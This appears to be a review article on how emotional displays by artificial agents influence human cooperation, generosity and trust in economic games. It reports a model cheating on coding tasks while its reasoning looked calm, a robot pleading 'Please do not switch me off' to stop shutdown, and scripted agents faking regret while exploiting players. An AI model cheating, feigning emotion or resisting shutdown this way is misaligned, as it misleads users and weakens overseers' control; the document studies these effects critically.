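# Affective manipulation by artificial agents: how emotional displays change human feelings and choices in single and repeated encounters

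## Emotional displays, the prisoner's dilemma and the question of intention

Affective manipulation means influencing people's feelings or choices through misleading or exploitative displays of emotion. Artificial agents are programs that interact with people through a screen character, a robot body, a voice or text. They can produce such displays easily and on cue, for example a smile, a regretful look or an apology in a chat window. Researchers have studied the effects mostly through simple games played for small sums of money. Games let the experimenter set the payoff for each choice and control the agent's actions separately from its facial expressions.

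In *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, de Melo and Terada (2020) had 321 people play 20 rounds of an investment game. In each round, the player and a partner choose between "project green" and "project blue" at the same time, without talking. If the player picks green and the partner picks blue, the player earns 2 points and the partner earns 7. If both had picked green, each would have earned 5. The partner's animated face then shows regret, and the player must decide whether to pick green again in the next round.

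Between people, regret of this kind usually implies some promise of better conduct. *Spontaneous vs. Strategic Guilt*, a study of how people repair trust, describes guilt after a betrayal as a signal of remorse and of a real intention to make amends. But the partner in this experiment was a computer script, although the instructions had described it as another participant. The script used one rule to pick the colour and a separate rule to pick the face. In one version, the colour rule was an extortion strategy, which cooperates just often enough to keep the partner cooperating while earning more than the partner. After exploiting a player, this version picked green with a probability of 53.8% and blue again with a probability of 46.2%, whether or not its face showed regret.

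In another version, the script followed a generous strategy, which rewards cooperation and punishes defection only mildly. After exploiting a player who had picked green, this version always picked green in the next round. The player saw the same regretful face in both versions, but cooperation followed it every time in this version and about half the time in the other.

### Feeling, display and strategy

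An emotional display is a visible, audible or written expression of emotion, whether or not anything is felt. A felt emotion is an experience, which researchers usually study by asking people what they feel. *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion* (Angelika-Nikita, de Melo and colleagues, 2022), for example, uses "feeling" to mean the emotion that a person reports.

Human emotional displays don't always match feelings either. People smile more often when they are happy than chance would predict, but *Faking It Isn't Making It*, a review of research on facial expressions, describes the relationship as weak and variable. People also put on expressions for strategic reasons. According to *Expression Authenticity*, observers are fairly good at naming the emotion on a face but much worse at judging whether it is authentic. The difference between human and machine displays is therefore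 one of degree and control, not a simple contrast between honest and dishonest faces. A person's display of regret has at least a loose connection to what that person feels and does next, while the designer of a scripted agent can set that connection to any strength, including zero.

Language models often write that they are happy to help or sorry for a mistake. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports patterns of internal activity in one of the company's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that correspond to concepts such as "calm" and "desperate". When the researchers artificially strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model cheated more often on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed composed. Calm or cheerful text is therefore a poor guide even to the internal activity that produced it.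 Anthropic states explicitly that these findings do not settle whether the model feels anything.

An agent's action strategy is the rule by which it chooses to cooperate or defect, independent of its emotional displays. In the experiments, the researcher can change either the strategy or the displays while holding the other constant.

### Why defection pays once, and why repetition matters

The investment game is a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the puzzle to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who discussed it at the Rand Corporation in 1950. The experimenters labelled cooperation green and defection blue so that words such as "cooperate" would not steer people towards a moral answer. In the main experiments,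 a player earns 7 points for exploiting a cooperator, 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection and 2 for being exploited.

In a single round, if the partner cooperates, the player gets 7 points by defecting and 5 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Defecting earns more either way, so two players who care only about their own points will both defect and get 3 each, although they could have had 5 each by cooperating.

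In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each player decides only once, a purely self-interested player has no reason to consider the partner's smile. Even if the smile predicted cooperation perfectly, defecting would still earn more points. If a display changes what people do in such a game, it must affect some motive other than the wish for points, such as a reluctance to exploit someone who seems decent.

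An interaction is one-shot if the partners will not meet again, however many decisions a participant makes in total. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, a study of people playing with chatbots, participants made ten decisions but knew they were meeting a new partner each time, so they had ten one-shot encounters.

In a repeated interaction, the same two parties meet again, and either can reward or punish what the other did before. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability δ, and that the partner cooperates until the player first defects, then always defects. A player who always cooperates can expect a total of 5/(1 − δ) points. A player who defects from the start gets 7 points in the first round and 3 in each later round, for an expected total of 7 + 3δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation earns at least as much when δ is at least (7 − 5)/(7 − 3) = 1/2.

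Repetition makes cooperation profitable only for a player who believes that the partner will reciprocate. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play repeated games with the language model GPT-5.2, with an 80% chance of another round each time. For the payoffs in these games, the same calculation gives a threshold of 35%, so another round was likely enough that cooperation could be profitable. Yet players who could not exchange messages with the model cooperated in only 49% of rounds.

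Most of the display experiments run for exactly 20 rounds, and in a game of fixed length, theory predicts that self-interested players will defect in every round. Nobody can punish a defection in round 20, so they defect there. Their choices in round 19 then have no influence on round 20, so they defect in round 19 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. One explanation is that each player suspects the other might not defect throughout, and even a slight suspicion can make cooperation worthwhile.

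Emotional displays have a practical value in repeated games that they lack in a single round, because the player's beliefs about the partner now affect how many points the player earns. A facial expression might inform those beliefs or distort them. Repetition also helps the player correct mistaken beliefs, because each round adds to the record of the partner's choices.

The player facing the regretful extortionist gets an average of 3.6 points in the next round by picking green again and 5.2 by switching to blue. But this extortion strategy never cooperates in the round after the player has defected. To make mutual cooperation possible again, the player must pick green while the agent picks blue, and score only 2 points again. Over a long game, a player who always cooperates averages about 3.9 points a round and the agent about 5.7, while a player who always defects gets 3. The player therefore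 does better by forgiving the agent, at least until the game is nearly over, although the agent benefits much more.

### Two patterns of display

The experimenters tied each of the agent's expressions to the outcome that had just occurred. They used two patterns, which differed only after mutual cooperation and after the agent exploited the player.

| Outcome of the round | Player's points | Agent's points | Cooperative display pattern | Competitive display pattern |
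|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5 | 5 | Joy | Regret |
| Agent exploits player | 2 | 7 | Regret | Joy |
| Player exploits agent | 7 | 2 | Anger | Anger |
| Both defect | 3 | 3 | Neutral | Neutral |

An agent that shows regret after mutual cooperation appears sorry to have missed a chance to exploit the player.

The same smile therefore has opposite meanings in the two patterns. An agent that gives the player's points as much weight as its own values mutual cooperation at 10 (5 + 5) and exploitation at only 9 (7 + 2), so it should smile after cooperation. An agent that counts only its own points values those outcomes at 5 and 7, so it should smile after exploitation. *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions*, by Terada, de Melo and colleagues, builds a formal model on this reasoning, in which observers try to infer how much weight someone gives the other party's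 payoff (their social value orientation). Inferring what someone wants from their emotional reaction is called reverse appraisal. The main rival explanation is emotional contagion, in which people come to feel an emotion because another party shows it. Under a simple version of that account, both smiles would have the same effect.

The patterns vary somewhat between experiments. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019), players earned 4 points for mutual defection instead of 3, and the agents showed sadness after mutual defection and no anger after being exploited. Both that study and *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations* (de Melo, Terada and Santos, 2021) included agents that kept a neutral face throughout. The 2020 experiment had no such control, so a gap between the two patterns could mean that cooperative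 displays encourage cooperation, that competitive displays discourage it, or both.

How often a player sees each face also depends on how the game goes. Once a generous agent with competitive displays settles into mutual cooperation with the player, it looks regretful every round, while a generous agent with cooperative displays smiles every round. The design therefore does not hold the total amount of smiling constant, so a comparison of average cooperation cannot by itself show that players interpret the faces in context. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) still used both display patterns but replaced the human players with language models.

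### Three senses of intention

The claim that the regretful extortionist misleads people about its intentions is ambiguous, because "intention" can refer to at least three things here.

An agent's "intention" can mean its designer's aim, which is the most familiar sense, what its strategy does, or the attitude its display suggests. All three differed in one agent from the experiments. The designers wanted to learn how faces and strategies combine and were not trying to exploit the participants. The agent's extortion strategy still took more than it gave, regardless of their aim. Yet when the agent showed regret after exploiting a player, the display suggested a partner who valued the player's payoff and would rather have cooperated.

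People arguing about manipulation can switch between these senses. Angelika-Nikita and colleagues recommend that ethicists look at the social function and intent of an artificial expression, and they warn that agents could manipulate feelings with displays disconnected from their underlying intentions. They also suggest that an agent might use cooperative displays to soften competitive actions that it has to take for reasons beyond its control. A designer could adopt that last idea with good motives and still build an agent whose face misrepresents its conduct. Whether the agent passes a test of "intent" then depends on whose intent, or what else, one examines. *Manipulation and the AI Act (2025)*, a legal analysis, adds the user's intention and the product's purpose, among other things, to the list of candidates. It also notes that one could drop intention altogether and ask what effects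 were foreseeable, as in negligence law.

A working definition can avoid some of this by leaving out the designer's motives. Affective manipulation would then mean shifting someone's feelings or choices through emotional displays that misrepresent what the agent is doing or will do, or that exploit the person's emotions against their interests. Not everyone would accept this definition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation (2026)*, for example, reserves "manipulation" for influence that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason.

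Misrepresentation and harm to the player's interests are separate charges, which is why the "or" in the working definition matters, and each needs its own evidence. If the regretful face persuades a player to keep cooperating with the extortionist, it misrepresents the agent's conduct, yet the player may finish with more points than by giving up and defecting. A display can also make an agent look less cooperative than it is, as when a generous agent that would have gone on cooperating smiles after exploiting a player and looks sorry after mutual cooperation.

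### What remains to be established

Measuring the size of the effect requires a comparison with a neutral face, and preferably with the effect of the agent's actions, since a display could have a reliable but small effect. In *Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas* (Oudah and Wooders, 2026), cooperation rose when pairs of people could see each other's expressions on simple avatars, but past actions remained the best predictor of what players did next.

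A misleading display should influence a player less over repeated rounds, since by round 15 the player has 14 outcomes to compare with the agent's face. Players' choices might recover even if their feelings do not, or the agent might keep an undeserved good reputation after the encounter ends. Twenty rounds in one sitting is also brief compared with months of conversation with a companion chatbot, a product designed to act as a friend or partner.

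Possible safeguards against affective manipulation include telling people that they face a machine, requiring an agent's emotional displays to match its conduct, testing products before release, and legal prohibition. Each relies on an assumption about how emotional displays work, and may do nothing if that assumption is wrong.

Much of the experimental evidence comes from one network of researchers around Celso de Melo, Jonathan Gratch and Kazunori Terada, and some of their papers use data from the same experiments. Angelika-Nikita and colleagues reanalysed the data from de Melo and Terada's 2020 experiment, and Terada and colleagues tested their model on data from the 711 participants in the 2021 reputation experiment. Agreement between papers that share participants is weaker evidence than agreement between independent laboratories.

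## Models of how displays work and when false ones survive

When an artificial agent exploits a player and then smiles, theories of emotion make different predictions about what the player will do next, because they differ on how a display influences a decision.

The simplest theory of emotional contagion implies that the smile will encourage cooperation. People tend to copy the expressions they see, and the theory holds that bodily feedback from the copied expression produces the matching feeling. The player would smile back, feel a little happier, and mistake this mood for a sign that the game is going well. People in a good mood may also act generously to stay in it, as van Kleef, de Dreu and Manstead (2010) note in *An Interpersonal Approach to Emotion in Social Decision Making*.

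Reverse appraisal implies the opposite. As de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues explain in *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, it builds on appraisal theories, which hold that an emotion arises when someone evaluates an event against their own goals. Here the agent shows joy after taking 7 points and leaving the player 2, so the player should conclude that the agent wanted this outcome and will try to get it again.

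In *How emotions regulate social life* (2009), Gerben van Kleef proposed the Emotions as Social Information account, in which displays can affect observers through both feelings and inferences. Van Kleef and colleagues argue that feelings have more influence when the situation seems cooperative, and inferences when it seems competitive or the observer is motivated to think carefully. A player who has just lost out to the agent probably sees the game as competitive, so the agent's smile should look like pleasure at the player's expense and provoke defection. If the player is tired or in a hurry, feelings should matter more.

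Those feelings need not match the agent's. *The Social Effects of Emotions* (van Kleef and Côté, 2021) describes an early experiment in which people who expected to cooperate with someone mimicked that person's smiles and grimaces, while people who expected to compete showed the opposite pattern. Van Kleef and Côté add that negative feelings have more influence when a display seems inappropriate, as a smile at someone else's loss may well seem. The account therefore predicts less cooperation in this case for more than one reason. But unless researchers measure beforehand how competitive the game seems to each player, the account can fit almost any result.

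The accounts also differ about regret. Under reverse appraisal, regret after exploiting someone suggests that the agent dislikes what it did and will cooperate next time. But people can believe this and still cooperate less in return. In negotiation studies that van Kleef and Côté review, people made smaller concessions to counterparts who expressed guilt or regret, although they rated these counterparts more favourably. *Inferring Intentions from Emotion Expressions in Social Decision Making* (Gratch and de Melo, 2019) reports a similar result from prisoner's dilemma games over video link, where players were more likely to defect against an opponent whose face signalled cooperation in the next round.

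### Testing the smile after exploitation

De Melo and colleagues tested these predictions online with 926 people. Participants imagined the first round of a prisoner's dilemma with a character called Ethan, watched his reaction to the outcome, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely he was to cooperate in the next round. Ethan showed an emotion on his face, stated the corresponding appraisal in text, did both, or did neither. For regret, the text was "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it".

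After Ethan had exploited the participant, regret raised the average rating from 3.2 to between 4.6 and 5.2. Text raised it about as much as the face did. Participants in the text-only version had no facial expression to copy, so the effect does not depend on catching the emotion through mimicry.

Expressing joy after exploitation made no significant difference to Ethan's average rating, which was 2.9 when he showed no emotion and between 2.7 and 3.0 when he expressed joy. This counts against simple contagion, since the smile did not help, but it also contradicts the drop that the researchers had predicted from reverse appraisal. They suggest that participants learned nothing from the smile that they had not already learned from the defection. In a later chapter, Gratch and de Melo nevertheless cite reduced cooperation after such a smile as something reverse appraisal explains. This experiment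 supports a lopsided version of the theory, in which regret can repair an impression damaged by exploitation but joy can hardly make it worse.

Another experiment by de Melo and colleagues, with 1,256 people, combined five displays with all four outcomes of the game. Averaged across outcomes, the displays had no significant effect on expected cooperation. Their effect depended on which outcome they followed, as reverse appraisal implies. If smiles simply spread good feeling, and good feeling raised expectations of cooperation, smiles should have raised those expectations on average.

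Both experiments asked about expectations in imagined games, which favours a theory about inference. De Melo and colleagues also had 145 students play 15 real rounds and answer questions about the agent's appraisals before each new choice. The answers statistically accounted for the effects of joy and regret on cooperation, except for joy after exploitation. But the questions may have led the students to reason about what the agent wanted.

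None of this rules out contagion. De Melo and colleagues accept that feelings and inferences can operate together and perhaps interfere with each other. Van Kleef and Côté find plenty of evidence that emotions spread between people, even through text messages, but consider the evidence that mimicry is the cause mixed at best. Emotions might instead spread because people take another person's perspective or adopt that person's view of the situation.

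### An observer who calculates

Terada and colleagues turned reverse appraisal into a calculation. In their model, the observer estimates a partner's social value orientation as an angle, θ. The partner gives its own points a weight of cos θ and the observer's points a weight of sin θ, so the utility of an outcome is

U = cos θ × (partner's points) + sin θ × (observer's points).

At 0 degrees, the partner cares only about its own points. At 45 degrees, it gives both players' points the same weight, about 0.71. At negative angles, it wants the observer to lose points.

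For a self-interested partner (0 degrees), the utilities are its own points in the investment game, from 7 for exploiting the observer down to 2 for being exploited. For a prosocial partner (45 degrees), mutual cooperation has the highest utility, at 7.07. Exploiting and being exploited both have a utility of 6.36, because the two players' points total 9 either way, and mutual defection has the lowest, at 4.24.

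The next step converts the four utilities into positive shares that add up to 1, using a formula known as a softmax:

V(outcome) = exp(κ × U(outcome)) / sum of exp(κ × U) over all four outcomes.

The sensitivity κ controls how strongly the shares favour the best outcome. Terada and colleagues do not report the value they used, so this example uses κ = 1. The self-interested partner then gives exploiting the observer an 86% share and mutual cooperation 12%. The prosocial partner gives mutual cooperation 49% and each kind of exploitation 24%.

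The model calculates the probability that the partner cooperates by adding the shares of the two outcomes in which the partner does so, which gives 0.12 for the self-interested partner and 0.73 for the prosocial one. This rule is a considerable simplification because it leaves out what the partner expects the observer to do and any thought of later rounds. In a repeated game, a self-interested partner may cooperate for a long time because cooperating is in its own interest, and the model would treat all of that cooperation as evidence of concern for the observer.

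For displays, the model divides each outcome's share by the partner's largest share. The result, called satisfaction, is 1 for the partner's favourite outcome and lower for the rest. The probability of joy equals satisfaction. The probability of regret, of anger after the observer exploits the partner, or of a neutral face after mutual defection equals 1 minus satisfaction.

| What the observer sees | Probability if self-interested (0°) | Probability if prosocial (45°) | Which type the evidence favours |
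|---|---|---|---|
| Partner cooperates | 0.12 | 0.73 | Prosocial, 6 to 1 |
| Partner defects | 0.88 | 0.27 | Self-interested, 3.3 to 1 |
| Joy after mutual cooperation | 0.14 | 1 | Prosocial, 7.4 to 1 |
| Regret after mutual cooperation | 0.86 | 0 | Rules out prosocial |
| Joy after exploiting the observer | 1 | 0.49 | Self-interested, 2 to 1 |
| Regret after exploiting the observer | 0 | 0.51 | Rules out self-interested |
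| Anger after being exploited | 0.99 | 0.51 | Self-interested, 2 to 1 |
| Neutral after mutual defection | 0.98 | 0.94 | Almost neither |

Finally, the observer updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior belief in each orientation by the probability of the partner's action and the probability of its display. The general formula raises each term to a power so that some can count more than others, but Terada and colleagues set all the powers to 1. An observer who starts with even odds and sees mutual cooperation followed by joy multiplies 6 by 7.4 and gets odds of about 44 to 1 in favour of the prosocial type. If the partner instead exploits the observer and shows joy, the odds become 6.6 to 1 in favour of the self-interested type.

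The full model applies the same steps to every angle at once. Terada and colleagues trace one case in which a participant had heard that a partner had a bad reputation, so the prior centred on 0 degrees. The partner was in fact generous and showed cooperative displays. Two rounds of mutual cooperation with joy shifted the estimate towards the prosocial side. In round 3, the participant exploited the partner, whose anger partly reversed the shift. In round 4, the partner defected but showed regret, which moved the estimate back towards the prosocial side. After 20 rounds, the best estimate was 41 degrees, with a 69% chance of cooperation.

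### What a single false display does in the model

Because of the zeros in the table, a single display can permanently rule out a type of partner. Imagine an observer who is 99% sure that a partner is self-interested. The partner exploits the observer, and a script makes it display regret. Under the printed formulas, a self-interested partner never shows regret at that point, so the observer's belief that the partner is self-interested falls from 99% to zero. Later defections cannot raise it, because zero multiplied by any amount of evidence is still zero.

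The choice of κ makes no difference here. Exploitation is the favourite outcome for every angle from about −104 to 34 degrees, so throughout that range satisfaction has a probability of 1 and regret a probability of zero. An observer who sees a single regretful face therefore rules out purely selfish partners, spiteful ones and even some who care moderately about the observer. Giving displays less weight would not change this, because zero raised to any positive power is zero, so the observer would have to ignore displays completely.

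The same problem can work against an honest partner. If an agent looks sorry after mutual cooperation, even by mistake, the observer rules out every angle between about 34 and 56 degrees, including the fully prosocial type. The paper also gives no formula for a neutral face after mutual cooperation or exploitation. The probabilities of joy and regret after mutual cooperation already add up to 1, which leaves no probability for a neutral face, yet a third of the partners in the experiment that supplied the data kept a neutral face throughout.

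These features follow from the assumption that displays are sincere. Terada and colleagues treat displays as signals of how the partner evaluates the outcome, and their model includes no partner who wants to be taken for a different type. A scripted display can therefore fool the model's observer completely, but this doesn't show that people are so easily fooled.

Comparison with an earlier model suggests that the assumption causes little error in a single round. *Bayesian Model of the Social Effects of Emotion in Decision-Making* (de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues, 2012) estimated its probabilities from the answers of 405 people who had imagined playing against expressive agents. After the agent exploited them, participants expected it to cooperate next time with a probability of 0.18 if it showed joy, 0.25 if it stayed neutral and 0.67 if it showed guilt. With even prior odds between the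 two types, the formulas of Terada and colleagues give 0.20 after joy and 0.73 after regret. The match is partly luck, since the earlier study used slightly different payoffs and the value of κ is only illustrative.

The difficulty arises when encounters repeat. Suppose the observer believes that a self-interested partner has some probability, f, of faking regret after exploiting them. Each time the partner exploits the observer and shows regret, the defection favours the self-interested type by 3.3 to 1, and the regret favours the prosocial type by 0.51/f to 1. If f is 5%, the regret is the stronger evidence, so the partner looks more prosocial after each exploitation. Above about 16%, the defection is the stronger evidence. If f is 50%, the observer learns almost nothing from the regret, and three regretful exploitations shift the odds by about 33 to 1 towards the self-interested type.

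More rounds therefore help an observer detect a false display if the observer readily suspects faking from the start, but they can further mislead a trusting observer. This qualifies the expectation that misleading displays lose their influence as a game goes on. It also suggests that a warning could help by raising f, although the calculation cannot show whether real warnings do so.

### How well the model fits people

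Among the 711 participants in the 2021 reputation experiment, Terada and colleagues found that the orientation the model inferred for each partner correlated at 0.36 with the participant's final rating of that partner's reputation. The model's predicted chance of cooperation correlated at 0.42 with what participants expected in the final round. Both correlations were statistically significant, but they correspond to only about 13% and 18% of the variation in people's answers.

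Even that much agreement may have little to do with displays. The model also uses the partner's initial reputation and actions, and either could produce a correlation on its own. Terada and colleagues note that the predictions cluster by strategy, with higher values for generous partners than for extortionists. In the original experiment by de Melo and colleagues, final reputations also depended far more on strategy than on displays. A more informative test would compare the full model with a version that left out faces. The 2012 paper made this comparison and found that including displays improved predictions of what people expected, although those people had seen only one imagined round with each agent.

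Terada and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They derived the display probabilities from theory without checking them against self-reports or physiological measurements. They also assumed that everyone gives the same weight to actions, displays and prior reputation, but some participants may ignore or misunderstand faces. The model covers only joy, regret and anger in one game.

The general approach has support outside this network. Houlihan's (2022) MIT doctoral thesis, *A computational framework for emotion understanding*, also explains how people interpret expressions as reasoning backwards from a theory of other minds, and uses a high-stakes televised prisoner's dilemma. This makes it more plausible that people reason in roughly this way, but it does not test the particular formulas above or their zeros.

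### When insincere displays spread through a population

The Bayesian observer judges one partner at a time. In a larger group, people can also rely on a partner's reputation with others. Cooperation can then benefit the cooperator through indirect reciprocity, in which someone who helps one person gains a good reputation and receives help from others. In *Evolution of indirect reciprocity under emotion expression*, Correia da Fonseca, de Melo and colleagues (2025) simulated what happens when displays affect these reputations.

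The simulated population has 50 members, who meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator loses 1 point and the partner gains 5. Each member follows one of four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, cooperate only with partners who have a good reputation, or cooperate only with partners who have a bad one. Each member also has either the cooperative or the competitive display pattern. Any strategy can be paired with either pattern, and members lose no points by displaying emotion, so a member can always defect and still look regretful.

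Successful combinations of strategy and display pattern spread by imitation. A member plays 50 games, compares its score with that of another member who has also played 50, and may copy the other's combination. The probability of copying rises with the other's lead in score. Occasional random changes introduce new combinations.

The simplest rule for assigning reputations is image scoring, under which cooperation earns a good reputation and defection a bad one. Image scoring works badly when members make mistakes, because one accidental defection ruins a cooperator's reputation and others then refuse to help. It also gives a bad reputation to members who refuse to cooperate with known defectors, because any refusal counts as a defection.

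Correia da Fonseca and colleagues made one exception to this rule. A member with a good reputation keeps it after defecting if it has the cooperative display pattern. They adapted this exception from the 2021 reputation experiment, where extortionists with good reputations kept them if they showed cooperative displays. A member with a bad reputation must cooperate to recover, whatever its display pattern.

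The parameter γ (gamma) is the probability that a judgement follows the forgiving rule, which takes the display into account. Otherwise the judgement follows plain image scoring, which ignores the face. In the main simulations, members made three kinds of error, each about once in 500 interactions: failing to carry out an intended action, misperceiving a partner's reputation and assigning the wrong reputation.

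Cooperation stayed low under plain image scoring but rose under the forgiving rule as judgements took displays into account more often (higher γ). Under that rule, the cooperative display pattern and the strategy of cooperating only with well-regarded partners also became more common as γ rose. The trend reversed above a γ of about 0.95. At γ = 1, when every judgement took displays into account, cooperation collapsed and members who always defected took over.

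The collapse can be explained by counting how often a defector with cooperative displays defects before it loses its good reputation. Without errors, each defection goes unpunished with probability γ and ends that reputation with probability 1 − γ. The defector therefore defects 1/(1 − γ) times on average, including the defection that ends its good reputation. This comes to 2 defections when γ is 0.5, 10 when γ is 0.9, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. At γ = 1, the defector never loses its good reputation.

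The same calculation explains why a little scepticism works so well below that point. Suppose a cooperator defects only by accident, once in 500 interactions. At γ = 0.9, it loses its reputation after one accident in ten, so it can expect to keep its reputation for about 5,000 interactions, compared with 10 for the smiling defector. Nobody in the simulation can tell sincere regret from insincere regret. The insincere member loses its reputation sooner only because it defects more often, and at γ = 1 this difference no longer affects how long they keep their reputations.

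The payoffs give a rough idea of when faking becomes profitable. In a population whose members all cooperate with well-regarded partners, each member gains 4 points a game, or 200 over 50 games. A smiling defector who starts with a good reputation gets 5 points a game until it loses that reputation and nothing afterwards. Over 50 games, this comes to about 50 points when γ is 0.9 and about 92 when γ is 0.95, and it exceeds 200 only once γ rises slightly above 0.99. In the simulation, cooperation begins to fall at lower values of γ, but this calculation leaves out errors, random changes and the unconditional cooperators whom a defector can exploit even with a bad reputation.

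Once constant defectors have taken over, reputations no longer affect anyone's choices. Displays then don't affect scores, so neither display pattern has an advantage, and a regretful face carries no information about what the agent showing it will do.

Gratch (2025) writes in *Do Emotional Expressions Impact Cooperation?*, an essay about the work, that defectors who feigned cooperative emotions were "identified and punished over time". In the simulation, these defectors lose their reputations because some judgements ignore displays, not because observers learn to recognise fakes, as the quotation could suggest. Those judgements do just as much damage to the reputation of a sincere member who defects by accident.

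Correia da Fonseca and colleagues consider γ = 1 unrealistic because most people would have to consistently hide selfish intentions behind cooperative faces. They also cite the view that facial expressions are harder to fake than words. That view offers little reassurance about artificial agents, which can show regret on cue. But the results below γ = 1 don't depend on faking being difficult. Faking carries no penalty anywhere in the simulation, and cooperation is protected because some judgements rest on conduct alone.

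The forgiving rule goes beyond the evidence for it. In the 2021 experiment, the well-regarded partners who kept their reputations were extortionists, who cooperated in many rounds. The simulation applies the same forgiveness to members who never cooperate, and real observers might lose patience with them much sooner. The simulation also assumes that everyone learns of each new reputation immediately and that γ is the same for the whole population and never changes. If members could become more sceptical after being exploited, the collapse at γ = 1 might not last.

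The benefit of forgiving displays also depends on the original rule. A stricter rule called stern judging approves of members who cooperate with the well-regarded and refuse to cooperate with the rest. It already handles errors so well that taking displays into account brought no improvement in a preliminary analysis by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues. In the simulation, displays help most when the record of conduct is easy to misjudge.

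## Experiments with a single decision

False emotional displays should work best in a single encounter, because the person has no record of the agent's conduct to compare with its display. Experimenters have tested how much people offer or donate, whether they switch off a robot, and how far they concede in a negotiation. In a negotiation, even a selfish person has reason to heed an agent's angry face, because the agent could refuse to make a deal. Someone donating to charity has no such reason, so a face can influence the donation only through something like sympathy, guilt or a wish to please.

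### Faces that react to an offer

In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of a sum of money. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares. Otherwise, neither gets anything. In *Emotional Expression in Simple Line Drawings of a Robot's Face*, Terada and Takeuchi (2017) had 26 students each make one offer out of 100 points, worth about $10, to a small humanoid robot whose head was a screen showing a simple line drawing of a face. For half of the students, the mouth changed from a frown at low offers to a smile at high ones as they adjusted their offer with a slider. For the other half, the mouth stayed straight.

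Students who saw the changing face offered 51.6 points on average, compared with 38.7 for those who saw the static face. Ten of the 13 who saw it change realised they were playing against a program. Terada and Takeuchi repeated the experiment with 40 other students, who thought the face showed the reactions of someone they knew. The averages were similar, at 51.1 and 40.2.

The design has a serious confound, which Terada and Takeuchi acknowledge. The mouth was straight at an offer of 50, so a student who raised the offer just until the frown disappeared would have offered an equal split. The spread of offers fits this explanation, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points for the changing face and 17.4 for the static one. If students were just trying to remove the frown, a designer might get higher offers by placing the neutral expression at 60 or 70 points, but this experiment did not test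 that.

Terada and Takeuchi describe the higher offers as altruistic, but a selfish student could also have made them. A student who offers 51.6 points keeps 48.4, while one who offers 38.7 keeps 61.3 if the robot accepts. If the robot is certain to accept the higher offer, a selfish student should prefer it when they think the chance of the lower offer being refused is above about 21%. Across many ultimatum experiments, players refuse about 16% of offers, so the frown would only need to make refusal seem slightly more likely than usual.

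Takagi and Terada (2021), in *The effect of anime character's facial expressions and eye blinking*, studied donations, which the recipients could not refuse. They asked people online to imagine receiving 1,000 yen and to choose on a slider how much to give to children orphaned by traffic accidents. An anime character above the slider either looked sad at zero, neutral at 500 yen and happy at 1,000, or stayed neutral throughout. Among the 98 people analysed, the average donation was 456 yen with the changing expression and 313 yen without it, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Making the character blink more often at low donations had no detectable effect.

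Fear of rejection can't explain this result, since the character could neither refuse the money nor receive it. The mechanism is still unclear. People who rated the character as more lifelike gave more, but the changing expression did not significantly alter these ratings, so they do not explain why the expression raised donations. Participants may also have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see from the way the face brightened as the slider moved.

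Neither experiment included a group that saw no face, and a study with human faces suggests that this omission matters. In *Between Joy and Sympathy* (Weiß, Hein and Hewig, 2021), 106 people divided an imaginary €10 with strangers who could not refuse. They first made one decision without seeing a face, then 20 more after seeing a photograph of the recipient. They gave more to recipients with smiling or sad faces than to those with neutral ones, and less to those who looked angry or disgusted.

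However, no expression increased giving compared with the decision participants made without seeing a face. Offers were on average 0.5% lower for smiling faces, 6% lower for sad ones, 13% lower for neutral ones, 27% lower for angry ones and 36% lower for disgusted ones. A smile may therefore have done little more than offset the effect of seeing a neutral face. The faceless decision always came first, so participants may also have become less generous as the task went on. Even so, the anime character's changing expression might have raised donations partly because an unresponsive face discouraged giving.

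### A robot that asked to stay on

The best-known experiment on pleas from a machine was done outside the network of researchers around de Melo, Gratch and Terada. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, studied 85 people, nearly all students. Each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked.

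For about half of the participants, the robot responded by pleading "Please do not switch me off!" and saying that it was scared. Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who did not hear it. Those who switched the robot off hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds if they had heard the plea and 4.7 seconds if they had not.

The researchers asked the 14 people who had left the robot on why they had done so. Eight said they felt sorry for it, and six said they did not want to act against its will. A few gave reasons that had little to do with emotion, such as having a free choice or being afraid of doing something wrong.

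Horstmann and colleagues had expected the robot's plea to work better after a friendly conversation. With some participants, the robot joked and talked about itself, while with others it only recorded their answers. But people who heard the plea after the impersonal exchange hesitated longer, for 14.4 seconds compared with 6.2 after the friendly one. The style of conversation made no significant difference to how many people left the robot on.

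Horstmann and colleagues suggest that a machine-like robot's sudden display of fear clashed with people's impression of it, and that they needed time to make sense of this. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and the evidence for it is rough. The standard deviation of the longer hesitation times was 15.4 seconds, more than their average, so a few very long pauses could account for much of the difference. The times also exclude everyone who left the robot on. Horstmann and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Bartneck and colleagues, in which people hesitated three times longer to switch off a robot that had been agreeable and intelligent during a game. Taken together, the two experiments leave it unclear whether rapport strengthens a plea.

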